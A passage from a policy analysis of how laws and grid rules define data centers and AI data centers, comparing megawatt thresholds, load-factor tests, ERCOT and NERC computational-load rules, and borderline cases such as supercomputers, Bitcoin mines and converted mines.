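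Taken literally, the definition could even have covered the wrong data centers. Some operators use machine learning to control their cooling. A cloud data center that did this would operate partly using AI even if it had no accelerators, so its owner could claim to run an AI system. The owner of a building full of accelerators with conventional cooling controls could make that claim for the servers, but less easily for the building itself.

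The uncertainty would have mattered most for state laws that single out data centers. New Jersey, for example, now requires utilities to write special rules for certain data centers so that other customers don't pay for those data centers. A data center owner could have challenged that law under the ban, and a court would have had to decide whether the building was an AI system. The Senate removed the ban before the bill became law. According to Center for American Progress Action, the Trump administration has claimed that its later attempts to override state AI laws leave local control of data centers intact.

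## Regulating by size and leaving AI out of the definition

Utilities, energy regulators and many state legislatures avoid defining AI by writing rules that apply to any data center, or any electricity customer, above a certain number of megawatts. For example, the South Dakota Legislature's *Definition of data center* (2026) covers a centralized repository for electronic data "with a peak demand of ten megawatts or greater". It doesn't mention AI, accelerators or cooling.

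### The case for counting megawatts

Regulators writing rules about the cost of connecting a data center to the grid gain nothing from knowing what its computers do. A utility has to build the same substation for a 50 MW data center whether the servers train a model or store photographs. If the customer leaves after two years, everyone else on the network has to pay for that substation.

Reading a meter also settles most disputes. A landlord and a tax inspector could argue for years about whether 20% of a building is used for AI, but they can check the meter to see whether it drew 48 or 52 MW. Utilities have billed large customers for their peak demand for decades, so both sides already trust the meter. Florida's SB 484 defines the peak as the highest average load over any 15-minute interval in a month, according to FSU College of Law.

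Before a site opens, it has no power use to measure, so most of these laws also accept a forecast. Florida's law uses the "anticipated" peak. A forecast of power is more reliable than a forecast of AI use. Developers can promise to do AI work at no cost, but a developer who asks for too little power can't run the site, and one who asks for too much may have to pay for the excess.

Supporters can also point out that a neutral rule mostly applies to data centers anyway. PJM, the grid operator for a region from New Jersey to Chicago, forecast that its peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts (GW) from 2024 to 2030. Data centers account for 30 GW of that growth, according to *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission. In Texas, data centers and cryptocurrency mines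 make up more than 80% of requests to connect large loads, according to Henry's *Large Load Update* (2026).

### Seven thresholds

The rules in this table cover data centers as a class, whatever they compute.

| Rule | Threshold | What officials measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | 10 MW | Peak demand | Law |
| Florida SB 484 | 50 MW | Highest 15-minute average in a month, at one location | Law, signed May 7 |
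| Kentucky HB 593, as introduced | 15 MW and a 60% load factor | Expected or actual peak, and monthly load factor | Apparently not enacted |
| Utah proposal | 10 MW and 100 MW | Contracted power plus on-site generation | Draft, discussed in committee on August 19 |
| S. 5054, disclosure section | 25 MW | "Power demand", undefined | Not enacted |
| Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill | 3 MW | Critical load | Proposed |
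| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | 0.5 MW | Installed IT power | In force |

The Kentucky bill appears not to have become law. The state's legislative session ended in April, and Debtwire's *State-level data center acts 2026* (2026), which lists acts that governors had signed by June 14, includes none from Kentucky.

The numbers don't all measure the same kind of power. The EU threshold counts only IT power, so it corresponds to about 0.76 MW of facility power at the worldwide average ratio of facility to IT power, 1.52. Singapore's "critical load" normally means the equipment that must never lose power, which is mainly the computers, so 3 MW there would be roughly 4.6 MW of facility power.

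*Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, a policy brief by Scott (2026), gives typical sizes. A data center that one company runs for its own use is usually rated at 5 to 10 MW, and the largest cloud and AI facilities at about 100 MW. Industry experts put the average US site at 40 MW in 2025. South Dakota's threshold therefore excludes most data centers that companies run for their own use, and Florida's excludes even the average site.

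Florida counts the combined load at one location, including all the tenants in a colocation building. Three tenants who together draw 60 MW in one building bring it under the law, even though none of them reaches 50 MW alone. A company with three 20 MW buildings in different cities isn't covered, because the statute doesn't add up a customer's separate locations. This makes sense for the grid, since each building puts load on a different part of the network, but it also gives developers a reason to consider how the boundaries of a location are drawn.

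The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Definition (proposed)* (2026) would add contracted power to the capacity of generators on the site, so a data center that runs on its own gas turbines couldn't avoid the size thresholds by buying little power from the utility. But the draft counts any generation equipment that is located at the data center and serves it, with no exception for emergency generators. On a literal reading, a site with a 60 MW contract and 60 MW of backup diesels has a capacity of 120 MW. It would fall into the category for 100 MW or more, even though it can never use more than 60 MW.

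The Utah draft also brings back a test of use by excluding facilities whose computers support a "primary business activity" other than handling digital data. This probably exempts a hospital or a factory with a large server room. But a carmaker that trained driving software in its own 100 MW data center could claim the same exemption on the grounds that its primary business is making cars.

S. 5054, Senator Warner's bill, would require operators at or above its threshold to report each year their monthly electricity and water use, peak demand and backup power. Knowingly filing a false report could bring a fine of up to $100,000 a day. Officials could check an operator's figures without entering the building by asking the local electric and water utilities for the same information.

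**Singapore** would require a license for every data center at or above its threshold and set efficiency requirements. Pinsent Masons' *Singapore and Malaysia approach data centre development with different strategies* puts the maximum penalty at S$1 million or 10% of a company's annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is greater. The threshold is low because land and power are scarce there. The country has about 1,400 MW of data centers, only 14 times the capacity of one very large American site.

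**The European Union** can set an even lower threshold, 0.5 MW, because the duty is light. Since 2024, operators have had to report figures such as energy use, water use and waste heat to a European database. Three of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks at full power would exceed the threshold, but so would about 65 ordinary racks at the 7.8 kW average.

### What load factor adds

Kentucky's bill sets a 60% threshold for load factor, which is average power use divided by peak use. A customer drawing 15 MW without interruption would use 10,800 megawatt-hours (MWh) in a 30-day month, so a customer with the same peak would reach the threshold at 6,480 MWh. A factory that drew 15 MW for one eight-hour shift on 22 days of that month, and nothing the rest of the time, would use 2,640 MWh, a load factor of 24%.

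The factory and a data center with the same peak need the same substation, but the data center needs power plants to run for many more hours, including at night. It is also almost certain to be drawing power when everyone else's demand peaks. Utilities used to welcome such customers and often gave them discounts, because a customer who buys more electricity through the same wires covers more of the cost of those wires. The Kentucky bill instead makes steady demand a condition for stricter terms, which cover generation as well as wires. The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to data centers* (2026) would require a dedicated source of power for data centers above 250 MW, or above 25 MW if they are customers of a city-owned utility.

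The bill already limits its definition to facilities used mainly for electronic information services, which excludes factories whatever their load factor. The 60% condition therefore mostly exempts data centers that sit partly idle. Examples would include a backup site that a bank switches on only in emergencies and a cryptocurrency mine that shuts down whenever electricity is expensive.

Load factor does little to identify AI data centers. A training hall, a busy cloud region and a cryptocurrency mine that runs nonstop would all exceed 60%. Demand at an inference site rises and falls with its users' daily activity, but even if that demand varied evenly between 40% and 100% of its peak, the site's load factor would be 70%.

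Because the peak is in the denominator, an operator can lower the load factor by using more power for a short time. A site that averages 11 MW and peaks at 18 MW has a load factor of 61%, which meets the condition. If the operator ran every machine at once and reached 19 MW, the load factor would fall to 58%, too low to meet it. The bill refers to a peak of "real-time energy demand" and doesn't specify how long the peak must last. Florida's 15-minute average would make this more expensive but still possible.

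The bill does have one good safeguard. It counts any project approved for the state's data center tax exemption as a data center, whatever its size or load factor, so a company can't claim the tax break and then deny that the project is a data center when it signs an electricity contract.

Arizona takes this approach but imposes a lighter duty. An act signed on June 4 requires certain utilities to file quarterly reports on new "extra high load factor" customers, according to Debtwire.

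### Rules for every large customer

The most neutral design regulates customers by size and doesn't mention computing. Texas adopted it in 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which sets standards for connecting large customers to the grid. The law has a 75 MW threshold, and at that level Texas doesn't distinguish between industrial and computing loads (Brinckman, 2026, *NERC Computational Load Standards*), so a steel mill and an AI data center follow the same procedure.

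Texas used to study requests one after another, but it is changing the procedure because so many customers have applied. On June 18, 2026, its utility commission approved a system for studying requests above 75 MW in batches (Henry, *Large Load Development*).

The federal government has had more trouble agreeing on a rule. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy proposed that FERC take charge of connecting customers of 20 MW or more, according to the R Street Institute (2025). FERC did not adopt a national rule but in June 2026 ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose changes, as Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*.

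The order to PJM suggests a definition of a large load that depends on the customer's connection to the grid. The customer must:

- be a new commercial or industrial customer
- be at a single site, even if it has several connections to the grid
- have a peak load of 50 MW or more
- connect at more than 69 kilovolts (kV)
- not share its connection with a power plant.

The voltage condition separates customers on the high-voltage network from those on local distribution lines. It also shows that choosing 50 MW is partly a judgment about the network. FERC expects each operator to choose numbers that suit its own system. Comments to FERC varied, from the Illinois attorney general's support for 20 or 50 MW to the utility DTE's recommendation of a figure between 50 and 100 MW.

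The grid operators filed their proposals in November. PJM wants to study new large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, as Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. FERC had suggested that studies of large loads take no more than 60 to 90 days.

Treating all uses alike doesn't end arguments about fairness. On October 9, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan, which would have let the operator cut power to large customers that hadn't brought matching new generation. *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory. The dispute was over treating customers with and without new generation differently, regardless of how they used the electricity.

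### Rules for data centers alone

AEP Ohio, a utility serving Columbus and other parts of the state, singled out data centers. It had stopped accepting new ones in central Ohio in 2023 because its transmission network there couldn't carry all the power that developers had requested. In July 2025, the state's utility commission approved a tariff for new data centers larger than 25 MW. They must pay each month for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, including four years to ramp up. A data center that reserves 100 MW and uses 40 MW still pays for 85 MW. Owners must also prove that they can afford this, and pay a fee if they cancel.

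Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies objected that the tariff was discriminatory. Utility law generally allows different terms for different groups of customers only if the groups differ in a way that affects the cost or risk of serving them. A factory that reserves 100 MW can also close early and leave other customers with the bill. The companies argued that if this is the danger, the utility should ask every large customer for the same guarantees.

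AEP Ohio answered that no other industry was requesting nearly as much power. Data center developers had requested about 30 GW, several times what the utility's existing customers use at their peak. The loss of one factory would be manageable, but if a change in the technology market ended many projects at once, the remaining customers might have to pay for a network built for demand that never came.

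The requests fell to about 13 GW after the tariff took effect, which suggests that many were speculative but doesn't show that the rule had to be limited to data centers. Applying the same terms to every customer above 25 MW would have discouraged the same developers, but it would also have forced an ordinary factory to commit money for 12 years because of a risk that came mostly from another industry. The tariff's fairness depends on whether the law should judge customers individually or by the combined risk of their industry. The combined risk seems the better basis for a utility that has to plan a whole network, as long as the utility reconsiders the tariff if other industries start requesting power on the same scale.

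Oklahoma's legislature tried to avoid the choice. Its new Data Center Customer Ratepayer Protection Act defines "large load customers" as new facilities adding 75 MW or more, but does not include "traditional industrial customers," according to Debtwire's summary. A new aluminum smelter would presumably be exempt even if it were the same size as a data center covered by the law. Ohio's tariff makes the same distinction more openly.

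### Loads that switch off together

Grid operators have another reason to treat computers separately. When lightning or a fallen tree short-circuits a power line, the voltage in the surrounding area drops until protective equipment isolates the fault, usually within a fraction of a second. Most factories keep running during the drop. Computer power supplies are more sensitive, and a data center may switch to its batteries to protect them. In July 2024, data centers in northern Virginia did this almost simultaneously, and the grid suddenly lost about 1,500 MW of demand. Such a loss leaves generators producing too much power, which raises the grid's frequency and can force power plants to disconnect.

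In November 2025, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, proposed a category for such customers, "large electronic loads", in a *Nodal Protocol Revision Request* (2025). ERCOT changed the name to "large computational loads" in April 2026 because the abbreviation LEL already meant something else in its rules. The final definition, which took effect on August 1, covers any site of 75 MW or more where at least half the demand "consists of power electronic based load, specifically computational load", according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026). The definition lists data centers and cryptocurrency mines as examples.

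These customers must now stay connected through brief disturbances. For instance, if the voltage falls to between 50% and 80% of normal for up to half a second, the site must stay on the grid and return to at least 90% of its earlier power use within two seconds of the voltage recovering. A site that fails must investigate and submit a plan to fix the problem. The requirements exempt sites that were already running by November 14, 2025, and some that had signed contracts by then, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026).

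The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, argued that the rule singled out two industries and asked ERCOT to apply it to all large loads. ERCOT replied in its *NOGRR Comments* (2026) that some computing sites on its grid had dropped all or nearly all of their demand when a distant fault pushed their voltage just below 80% or 70% of normal for more than 20 milliseconds. Traditional large customers had mostly kept running through similar dips. ERCOT calculated that its system could withstand a sudden loss of 2,600 MW, or 3,200 MW with help from batteries, and expected computing loads to exceed that soon.

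This justifies separate treatment better than size alone, because it rests on a measured difference. But ERCOT's evidence had two weaknesses. First, every such event at a computing site in Texas had so far involved a cryptocurrency mine. ERCOT extended the rule to data centers because their equipment could be just as sensitive, which the Virginia event supports. Second, two other events involved an industrial customer with large electronic motor drives, which are also power electronics, but ERCOT left those for a later rule. So the definition is based on electrical behavior, but ERCOT still uses a list of industries to decide who must comply first.

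The coalition also asked ERCOT to apply the rule only to the computing share of a site's demand. Its *NOGRR Comments* (2026) suggested 70% as a starting point, based on typical ratios of facility power to IT power. The final rule instead lets cooling equipment switch off only when voltage falls below 35% of normal.

Two other organizations are writing similar definitions. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, proposed to define a large load as any customer above 50 MW, and a computational load as a large load with at least 25 MW of IT demand. Howland (2026) explains in *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* that the separate category lets MISO apply some requirements only to data centers.

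The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, started in April 2026 with a definition that covered sites of at least 20 MW with at least 1 MW of computing. That would have included a 100 MW steel mill with a large server room. The August version applies to sites that *primarily* contain computing equipment, draw 50 MW or more and connect at 100 kV or higher. It mentions AI only in a list with ordinary software services, cryptocurrency mining and other data center work, so an operator gains nothing by claiming to do one rather than another.

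Brinckman's figures show how NERC chose its threshold. NERC expects US data centers to have a total load of about 79,500 MW by the end of 2027. A 50 MW threshold would cover 86% of that load, and a 75 MW threshold would cover 80%. The standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*), and Brinckman expects FERC to decide in early 2027.

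### Where megawatts are the wrong measure

Megawatts are a good measure of a data center's burden on the grid, but a weaker measure of its water use and noise. Scott reports that a company data center can use 300,000 gallons of water a day and one of the largest sites 5 million. Those figures are roughly proportional to the sites' power, but a site that circulates coolant in sealed loops and releases heat through dry radiators may need very little water at any size. Idaho's new law therefore regulates cooling directly, requiring future data centers to use designs that don't consume water or to take their water from a municipal or district system. For noise, the distance to the neighbors matters too. Virginia requires developers of "high energy use" facilities to study the sound reaching homes and schools within 500 feet. In rules like these, a size threshold helps regulators decide which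 projects deserve a closer look.

A size threshold also covers large cloud data centers that do no AI work. Their owners could complain that they face new fees and delays because of other companies' AI boom. This complaint is weak against a grid rule, because a 60 MW data center needs a 60 MW connection whether or not it runs AI. It is more convincing against a rule that lawmakers justify by the dangers of AI but apply to every data center above a certain size.

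Size thresholds can also miss small AI data centers. A data center just under South Dakota's 10 MW threshold could hold about 5,400 H100s, seven times the number that triggers the US remote-access rule. One just under Florida's 50 MW threshold could hold about 27,000. Running at 40% of their rated speed, the 27,000 H100s would take less than four months to do the 10²⁶ calculations needed to train a recent leading model. These estimates assume that each H100 needs 1.4 kW of IT power, including its share of the server and network, and that the whole facility uses 1.3 times as much power as its IT equipment.

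NERC can reasonably ignore the 14% of data center load that its threshold leaves out, because small sites rarely endanger the grid. But that 14% is about 11,000 MW, and by the same arithmetic, a tenth of it could run more than 600,000 H100s. A government that relied on NERC's list to find out who was training advanced models would miss all of those chips.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this. A state that set it at 1 MW would cover many more AI sites, but also many data centers run by banks, universities and hospitals, and meter readings still wouldn't show which of them trained models. Regulators also can't use size alone to reserve a benefit for AI. If South Korea waived its grid assessment for every data center under 50 MW, cryptocurrency mines would qualify too.

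Supporters of neutral rules can accept all this and reply that such policies need a separate test. A state can charge every large customer for its substation, while an export-control office counts chips and a tax office asks what they are used for. S. 5054 already uses separate tests for reporting and taxes. A 30 MW cloud data center with no AI would have to report its water and electricity use but could keep its tax deduction, while a 5 MW AI data center would lose the deduction but would not have to report anything.

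## Where AI facilities and other facilities overlap

Any separate test for AI depends on officials being able to tell an AI data center from other computing facilities. That looks easy at a site like Fairwater, where thousands of identical GPU racks share one cooling system, but harder at a weather center that has bought the same accelerators or a former Bitcoin mine that now rents them out. The Tax Foundation, a US research group that favors letting companies deduct equipment costs immediately, complains that Senator Warner's bill and a similar proposal from Senator Ron Wyden would "draw arbitrary lines" between investments. Its objection is about tax, but it would apply to almost any rule for AI data centers if the physical differences are small.

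Most data centers were also not built for AI. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate by the Electric Power Research Institute that AI used 10% to 20% of data center energy in 2024. The share has grown since then, but a test still has to pick out AI sites from a much larger number of other data centers.

### Scientific supercomputers

Scientific supercomputers are the hardest facilities to tell apart from AI training clusters. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, ranked first on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers in November 2024. It has 44,544 AMD MI300A accelerators and draws about 30 MW. Its 87 liquid-cooled cabinets average around 340 kW each, more than the 227 kW of a Vera Rubin rack, though they are also bigger.

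Regulators can't identify the supercomputer's purpose from its chips either. An MI300A performs about 980 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,700, within 1% of an H100's. The whole machine has nearly 60 times the computing power that triggers the US remote-access rule. Yet it is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons, so that the United States can maintain them without test explosions. Much of that work is secret, and the laboratory doesn't publish how many hours of computing go to AI.

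Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano, runs both AI and other jobs, and AI's share can be roughly estimated. The machine has 10,752 NVIDIA GH200 chips, each of which combines a CPU with a GPU from the H100's generation, and it drew about 7 MW in its TOP500 test. MeteoSwiss, the national weather service, runs its forecasts on part of it. Swiss universities used another part to train Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters released in 2025. Their joint AI program has had access to more than 20 million GPU-hours a year, about 21% of the 94 million that the GH200s would supply if they all ran all year. Other users run AI jobs too, so 21% is a minimum for AI's share, and it is just above the 20% threshold in S. 5054.

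Nobody could determine that percentage by looking at the cabinets, because the same cabinets are used for weather forecasts and AI training at different times. The two jobs are also becoming harder to distinguish. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI forecasting model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. A definition that counts "operating artificial intelligence" would cover the AI forecast but not the physics-based one, although both serve the same users.

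An AI cluster can also rank among scientific supercomputers. Eagle, a cluster of 14,400 H100s in Microsoft's commercial cloud, ranked fifth on the TOP500 list in November 2025. To get on the list, Microsoft only had to run the standard test, which solves a huge set of equations.

Scientific computers used liquid cooling long before the AI boom. The Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985 sat in a tank of inert fluid, and the Congressional Research Service describes direct liquid cooling as a response to the needs of high-performance computing in general. Liquid cooling alone therefore does not show that a data center is used for AI, although AI companies now buy most of the equipment.

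The 64-bit arithmetic that simulations need is a better candidate for a dividing line, but it doesn't reliably separate AI machines from simulation machines. NVIDIA's B300, a chip aimed at AI, has only about 3% of the 64-bit speed of the B200 it followed. A regulator could tell the two kinds of machine apart from a data sheet if that trend had continued, but Rubin, the next generation, restored most of the lost speed. Programmers have also found ways to build accurate 64-bit results out of many low-precision steps, so a physicist can use an AI chip for simulation. An AI company can also train on a chip with fast 64-bit arithmetic that it doesn't need.

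Some supercomputers are easier to classify. Japan's Fugaku draws about 30 MW and is liquid-cooled, but it has 158,976 CPUs and no accelerators, so any test that requires GPUs or NPUs excludes it. Japanese researchers still used 13,824 of those CPUs to train a 13-billion-parameter language model on 380 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, the training took 3 × 10²² calculations, less than 1/3,000 of what a recent leading model requires. A government worried about leading models can therefore safely ignore CPU training for now.

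### Cryptocurrency mines

A Bitcoin mine resembles an AI training campus in its electricity use but in almost no other way. Its machines guess numbers and run each guess through a fixed formula, called a hash function, until one guess produces a result low enough to win a reward. The chips are built to compute only that formula, so they can't run a language model, even slowly. A typical machine, Bitmain's Antminer S21, is a metal box with fans at both ends that makes 200 trillion guesses a second and uses 3.5 kW.

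Cryptocurrency mining machines make their guesses independently, so they exchange almost no data. A mine with thousands of machines can run on an ordinary internet connection, while a training cluster of the same size needs miles of optical cable. Many mines also have no backup batteries or generators, because a power cut costs them some income but doesn't ruin any customer's work.

Tests of power and cooling don't detect these differences. Six Antminers on one shelf use 21 kW, enough to meet the 20 kW condition in S. 4214 if the shelf counts as a "server rack". Some miners immerse their machines in oil, which lets the machines run faster and last longer in hot places. Riot Platforms built immersion-cooled buildings with 200 MW of capacity at its mine in Rockdale, Texas. An inspector who saw only the drawings of such a building would find high power, dense equipment and liquid cooling.

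People also used GPUs to mine Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, and some of their warehouses held thousands of GPUs. The cloud company CoreWeave began in 2017 as one of these miners, later rented out its GPUs for film rendering and AI, and became one of the largest operators of AI clusters. In September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, so a large GPU site today is much less likely to be a mine. But a rule that relied on this would still depend on which currencies people choose to mine.

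### Two converted mines

A cryptocurrency mine already has a large grid connection, land and permission to use both, which are valuable because an AI site needs them too. Two conversions of mines into AI sites show how much of the rest of a mine can be reused.

IREN, an Australian company, ran a 50 MW Bitcoin mine in Prince George, British Columbia. In 2025 it began moving the mining machines to its other sites and installing NVIDIA Blackwell accelerators in their place. The company kept the grid connection, halls and air cooling, and added fast networking and backup power. It could keep air cooling because it bought servers with eight GPUs each and could spread them out. It planned a new 10 MW hall next door for the denser GB300 racks, which need liquid cooling.

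Core Scientific changed more at its mine in Denton, Texas, which it has been rebuilding since 2024 as a data center of about 260 MW for CoreWeave. It kept the site and its power supply, most of which is visible from the road or in a utility's records. It had to replace the miners and their simple ventilation, and add liquid cooling, backup power and optical fiber, mostly indoors.

Regulators can learn very little about how a data center is used from its building shell, but its cooling and network are good evidence of whether it could run dense training clusters. Prince George is harder to classify because an air-cooled hall can hold AI servers or other machines. A planning officer with an old permit and a satellite picture might have no reason to notice that the hall's use had changed.

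Conversions also expose an ambiguity in Executive Order 14318, which requires more than 100 MW of "new load dedicated to AI". If a 260 MW mine becomes a 260 MW AI data center, all the AI load is new but the grid supplies no more power than before. A developer would argue that "new" applies to the AI use. The order's separate condition about an "incremental electric load addition" slightly supports this argument, because it suggests that the drafters knew how to specify extra demand on the grid. But the order is about permits for new infrastructure, and a conversion needs much less of that.

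Supporters of S. 4214 could cite the same conversions to defend their bill. If owners can turn an immersion-cooled Bitcoin mine into an AI data center in a year or two, including the mine in a moratorium may be a reasonable precaution. The bill would still be clearer if it covered conversions explicitly instead of treating a Bitcoin mine as an AI data center.

### Rendering and other work on GPUs

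Studios, architects and game-streaming services still use GPUs for graphics. NVIDIA sells its L40S, a 350-watt server card, for both rendering and AI. Its total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,900 puts it in the upper tier of the US export controls, whether its owner uses it for rendering or AI.

Each frame of a film can be rendered on a different server, so rendering centers have little use for the fast links between GPUs that training needs, and the L40S GPU doesn't have any. This makes a rendering center easy to distinguish from a training cluster but hard to distinguish from an inference site, which also sends independent requests to separate servers. A studio could finish a film and then rent the same GPUs to a chatbot company without rewiring them.

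S. 5054's definition of a GPU includes image rendering, so it covers a studio's L40S but, read literally, may exclude the accelerators in El Capitan. Those are MI300As, and AMD removed the graphics hardware from that line of chips. A court would probably reject a reading that defeats the bill's purpose, and most large sites own at least one ordinary graphics card anyway. The bill's other condition would still exclude the studio unless AI took up 20% of its work. That share is getting harder to judge because studios increasingly use AI to clean up or generate images.

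AI can also run without GPUs. Intel has put circuits for AI arithmetic into its server CPUs since 2023. These CPUs are far slower than accelerators at AI work, but good enough for fraud checks, search ranking and small language models. An ordinary cloud data center may do a fair amount of this work, and a regulator who counted only accelerators would miss it.

### Dense racks in ordinary data centers

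The overlap affects more cloud halls than any other kind of facility. In the Uptime Institute's 2026 breakdown, 28% of sites have a typical rack between 10 and 50 kW and 3% are at 50 kW or more, so between 3% and 31% of sites have a typical rack above 20 kW. The share with at least one such rack, which is what matters under S. 4214, is bound to be higher.

In the institute's 2024 survey, 22% of operators used some direct liquid cooling, usually for a small part of their equipment. These figures don't separate AI from other work, so they can't give the exact share of dense or liquid-cooled racks outside AI. The best indication is that far more operators in the 2026 survey named business software than generative AI training as a reason for their densest racks. But this is weak evidence about racks above a 20 kW threshold, because a bank's densest rack might draw only 12 kW.

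The value of a physical sign also depends on how common AI sites are among the buildings an official looks at. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 90% of AI sites use direct liquid cooling and 15% of other sites do. Among 1,000 data centers of all sizes, 100 of them for AI, 90 AI sites and 135 others would have this cooling, so 60% of the sites flagged would not be AI sites. Among 100 very large sites, 60 of them for AI, the flagged sites would be 54 AI sites and 6 others, and only 10% would not be AI sites. A sign that works for the largest campuses can therefore fail badly when a legislature lowers the size threshold to cover data centers of all sizes.

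Both sides of the dispute therefore have good evidence. Very large new campuses filled with accelerators form a fairly distinct class, with a few supercomputers as borderline cases. Below about 50 MW, facilities vary continuously, from a cloud hall with two AI racks to one with two hundred.

South Korea's drafters expected such mixed buildings. 한 reports that they combined a test of share with a test of scale partly to include data centers that convert to AI in stages. That works for a subsidy, because an owner who has converted a third of a building deserves some help, but it doesn't identify a point at which the building becomes an AI data center in any physical sense.

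### Five sites under five definitions

Five imaginary sites show how the definitions treat these cases. They rest on the following assumptions:

- The megawatts in each site's name are its peak facility power, which is 1.25 times its IT power. All the sites are new, each has one owner and one location, and none has a green-building certificate.
- The training campus has 120 MW of IT power. Liquid-cooled GPU racks that do only AI work get 108 MW of it.
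- The cloud region has 24 MW of IT power. A quarter, or 6 MW, goes to 48 liquid-cooled GPU racks that do only AI work. The other 18 MW goes to 1,800 ordinary racks that do none.
- The supercomputer also has 24 MW of IT power, 20 MW of it for liquid-cooled GPU racks. It spends 15% of its time on AI and the rest on simulation.
- The Bitcoin mine has only mining machines, immersed in oil.
- The inference site has 2.4 MW of IT power, 2 MW of it for GPU racks. It answers requests for a chatbot with a million users.

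The table treats each site as if all five rules applied to it, wherever it is.

| Site | S. 4214 | S. 5054 | South Korea's November draft | Executive Order 14318 | South Dakota's 10 MW rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MW training campus | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 30 MW cloud region | Covered | Unclear | Covered, by scale | Not covered | Covered |
| 30 MW supercomputer | Covered | Unclear | Probably covered | Not covered | Covered |
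| 25 MW Bitcoin mine | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear |
| 3 MW inference site | Unclear | Covered | Covered, by share | Not covered | Not covered |

The training campus is the only site on which all five agree, and they agree only by a small margin. The executive order doesn't specify whether cooling counts as load "dedicated to AI", but the campus has 108 MW in GPU racks, so it qualifies either way. If its facility power were 1.5 times its IT power, it would have only 100 MW of IT power and would qualify only if officials counted the cooling.

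**The cloud region** meets the physical test in S. 4214 because it exceeds 20 MW and has liquid-cooled racks. It also passes the Korean test, since 6 MW is more than the 5 MW needed to qualify by scale. AI racks use 25% of the IT power but make up fewer than 3% of the racks, so the region meets the 20% threshold in S. 5054 if the threshold refers to power, but probably not if it refers to floor space. The region is much too small for the executive order, and South Dakota's rule applies to it because of its size alone.

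For **the supercomputer**, S. 5054 is unclear for a different reason. The bill refers to the part of a building that "is used" for AI and doesn't mention hours. AI takes up 15% of the machine's time, which is below the threshold, but the AI jobs may move around until nearly every rack has run one. This would matter only for a private owner, because a government laboratory pays no income tax and so has no deduction to lose.

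The Korean result is only probable because, as Shin & Kim note, a facility must also come under Article 25(1) of the AI Basic Act, which concerns data centers used to develop and use AI. That article sets no minimum for AI use, so 15% of the machine's time should be enough. A supercomputer used only for simulation could fail this test of use even though its racks would pass the drafters' physical test. Nobody has explained how officials would apply the two tests together.

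The rules give the oddest results for the mine and the inference site. The mine can't do any AI work, but S. 4214 covers it because the site exceeds 20 MW and the machines sit in liquid. The inference site runs almost only AI, but at 3 MW it falls well short of the bill's physical test. The bill covers it only if running a chatbot with a million users counts as operating AI models "at scale". S. 5054 and the Korean draft cover the inference site but not the mine, which has no accelerators. S. 5054 has no minimum size, and the inference site gives 83% of its IT power to GPU racks, above the Korean draft's 50% threshold for smaller facilities.

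It is unclear whether the mine counts as a data center under South Dakota's 10 MW definition. That definition, from the South Dakota Legislature's *Data Center Bill of Rights for Citizens*, lists the "dissemination, management, processing, and storage" of electronic data and doesn't mention cryptocurrency. A second act, which lets the state's utility commission charge large data centers for reviewing their electricity contracts, uses a similar definition but adds the words "including the mining of digital currency" (South Dakota Legislature, 2026). Governor Larry Rhoden signed both acts on March 24, 2026, according to Buffalo's Fire, a regional news site.

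The owner of a cryptocurrency mine could argue that legislators knew how to include mining but left it out of the Bill of Rights, and that a mine processes data but stores and distributes hardly any, while the definition joins all four activities with "and". The state could answer that "including" only introduces an example of what the definition already covered, and that the legislature had no reason to protect customers from the cost of a 25 MW data center but not from the cost of a 25 MW mine. The owner's argument fits the wording better, although the state's better fits the law's purpose, and the legislature could have settled the question by adding one phrase to the Bill of Rights.

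## How long a numerical threshold keeps its meaning

A numerical threshold is harder to settle than the wording of a definition, because the machines it measures keep changing. When President Biden's executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second in October 2023, no known AI cluster was that fast. Within a year, xAI had opened a cluster in Memphis with about 100,000 H100 chips. Its speed was 1% below the threshold counting 16-bit operations, and almost twice the threshold counting 8-bit operations.

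### Converting 10²⁰ operations into chips and megawatts

Dividing the threshold by a chip's peak speed gives the number of chips. For the H100 on 16-bit numbers:

10²⁰ ÷ (989.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 chips

The table shows the same calculation for other chips and bit lengths, using NVIDIA's published speeds without the speedup from skipping zeros. Power per accelerator is the maximum draw of a standard server or rack divided by the number of accelerators inside, plus 10% for the network. This figure excludes cooling.

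| Accelerator | IT power per chip | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers | 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 0.9 kW | 320,500 chips, 288 MW | 160,300 chips, 144 MW | 80,100 chips, 72 MW |
| H100 (2022) | 1.4 kW | 101,100 chips, 141 MW | 50,500 chips, 71 MW | Not listed |
| B200 (2024) | 2.0 kW | 44,400 chips, 89 MW | 22,200 chips, 44 MW | 11,100 chips, 22 MW |
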